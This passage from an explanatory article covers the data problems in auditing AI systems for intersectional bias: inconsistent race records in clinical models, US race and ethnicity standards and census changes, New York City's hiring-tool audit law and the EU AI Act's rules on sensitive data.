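The critics do not want to abolish subgroup tests. Kong writes that AI research can keep using categories but should examine them in relation to power, and *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* recommends that researchers work with the communities their systems affect. An auditor could ask those communities which other groups to test, though this would not solve the problem of small group sizes.

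### Data that nobody collected

Auditors can test only the groups that the records identify. Siddique, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension*, developed a checklist for judging whether a clinical model is biased. They report that there is no agreed best practice for collecting data on race. A patient's recorded race can depend on whether it comes from the patient's own description, a clerk's description or what the patient knows of their family history. An apparent gap in a model's performance between groups may therefore be due to differences in who filled in the form.

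The checklist asks for consistent categories with enough options, including one for people of more than one background. It also asks whether developers and later users classified patients in the same way. The researchers invited 21 experts to rate draft questions, and nine did. Their strongest agreement, 9.25 out of 10, was on collecting race data directly from patients with consistent definitions. Only one of the experts who answered specialized in health equity.

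Missing data can also bias an audit. Siddique and colleagues point out that gaps in a patient's data may reflect how much contact the patient has had with the health system. An auditor who drops incomplete records may therefore drop more people from the groups with the least access to care.

Developers of medical AI rarely publish results for subgroups. By May 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 1,247 devices that use AI. In a review cited by Bissoto and colleagues, fewer than 4% of FDA-approved AI devices came with information on race or ethnicity, fewer than 1% with information on socioeconomic factors, and fewer than 19% with information on age subgroups. Results for combinations of attributes are presumably even rarer.

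Privacy is a further limit. To compare error rates by ethnicity, a company has to store its customers' ethnicity, which it could misuse or leak. People with rare combinations of traits are easier to identify, and the smallest group in the intensive-care audit by Al Noman and colleagues had nine patients. Himmelreich and colleagues say that privacy can be a good reason not to collect more data, but that wanting to keep a fairness score looking good is not. Clustering has an advantage here because the algorithm can form groups without demographic records.

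### The US standard for race and ethnicity

American hospitals and employers often follow the categories in Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, the federal standard for data on race and ethnicity. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has the final say on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) describes how the categories have changed. The 1977 version listed four races, one of which was "Asian or Pacific Islander", and asked separately whether a person was of Hispanic origin. People of mixed background went into the category that best matched how their community saw them. In 1997, OMB separated Pacific Islanders from Asians and made self-identification the preferred method.

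OMB revised the standard again in March 2024. Forms will ask about race and ethnicity in a single question, with a new category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent. Agencies must also collect, by default, the detailed categories that an auditor needs to split a coarse group. For example, a person who ticks "Asian" can also specify a group such as Chinese, Filipino or Korean.

The revision remains in force, but its future is uncertain. In September 2025, OMB (2025) confirmed that the new categories "continue to be in effect" but gave agencies more time to adopt them. The deadline is now September 28, 2029, according to DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*. In March 2026, OMB (2026) also extended the deadline for agencies to submit their plans by a year, to March 2027. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) had already reported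 that, according to an official, the administration was reviewing the changes and might not use them.

In May 2026, the Census Bureau put off adopting the categories itself, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*. Two weeks later, the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director, Russ Vought, published an attack on the standard.

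Wang (2026), in *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*, reported that the administration went further in September and proposed that the census stop asking about race. The plan concerns the 2030 census and had drawn more than 108,000 public comments by the start of November, according to the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm's *For the First Time in 236 Years* (2026). Brookings' *The Trump administration wants to eliminate census questions on race* argues that the change would harm Native Americans' rights and funding. Mandapat (2025), in *Counting Race*, reports that Americans disagree about whether the government should ask about race at all.

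If the census stopped asking about ethnicity, hospitals could still record it for their patients, but researchers would lose a benchmark. Siddique and colleagues recommend comparing the patients in a model's training data with census figures to see whether the data represent the people doctors will use the model on.

### Rules for hiring tools and for sensitive data

New York City requires intersectional testing of automated tools that screen job candidates. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, of each racial or ethnic category, and of each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each rate by that of the most-selected group to get an impact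 ratio. If a tool selects 40% of white men, the most-selected group, and 26% of Black women, the ratio for Black women is 0.65.

The city sets no minimum ratio, and auditors may leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data. The audit combines attributes but does not divide them into finer groups, so all Asian candidates fall into a single category. It also compares selection rates rather than errors, so it cannot show whether a tool rejects qualified Black women more often than other qualified candidates.

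Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. They cautioned that a missing report does not prove a violation, since employers can decide whether their tool falls under the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller criticized the city's enforcement. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

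European Union data protection law generally forbids organizations to process information about ethnicity, health or sexual orientation, with some exceptions. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds an exception for developers of high-risk systems who need such data to detect and correct bias. They may use it only if other data, including artificial or anonymous data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to it and delete it once they have corrected the bias, and they may not share it with other organizations. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and postponing the obligations for high-risk ones.

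The Act requires developers to look for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it does not list the groups or combinations to test. Permission to use sensitive data helps only where someone has collected it. France restricts the collection of data on race and ethnicity, so an auditor there may have no ethnic categories to combine with sex or divide into finer groups.
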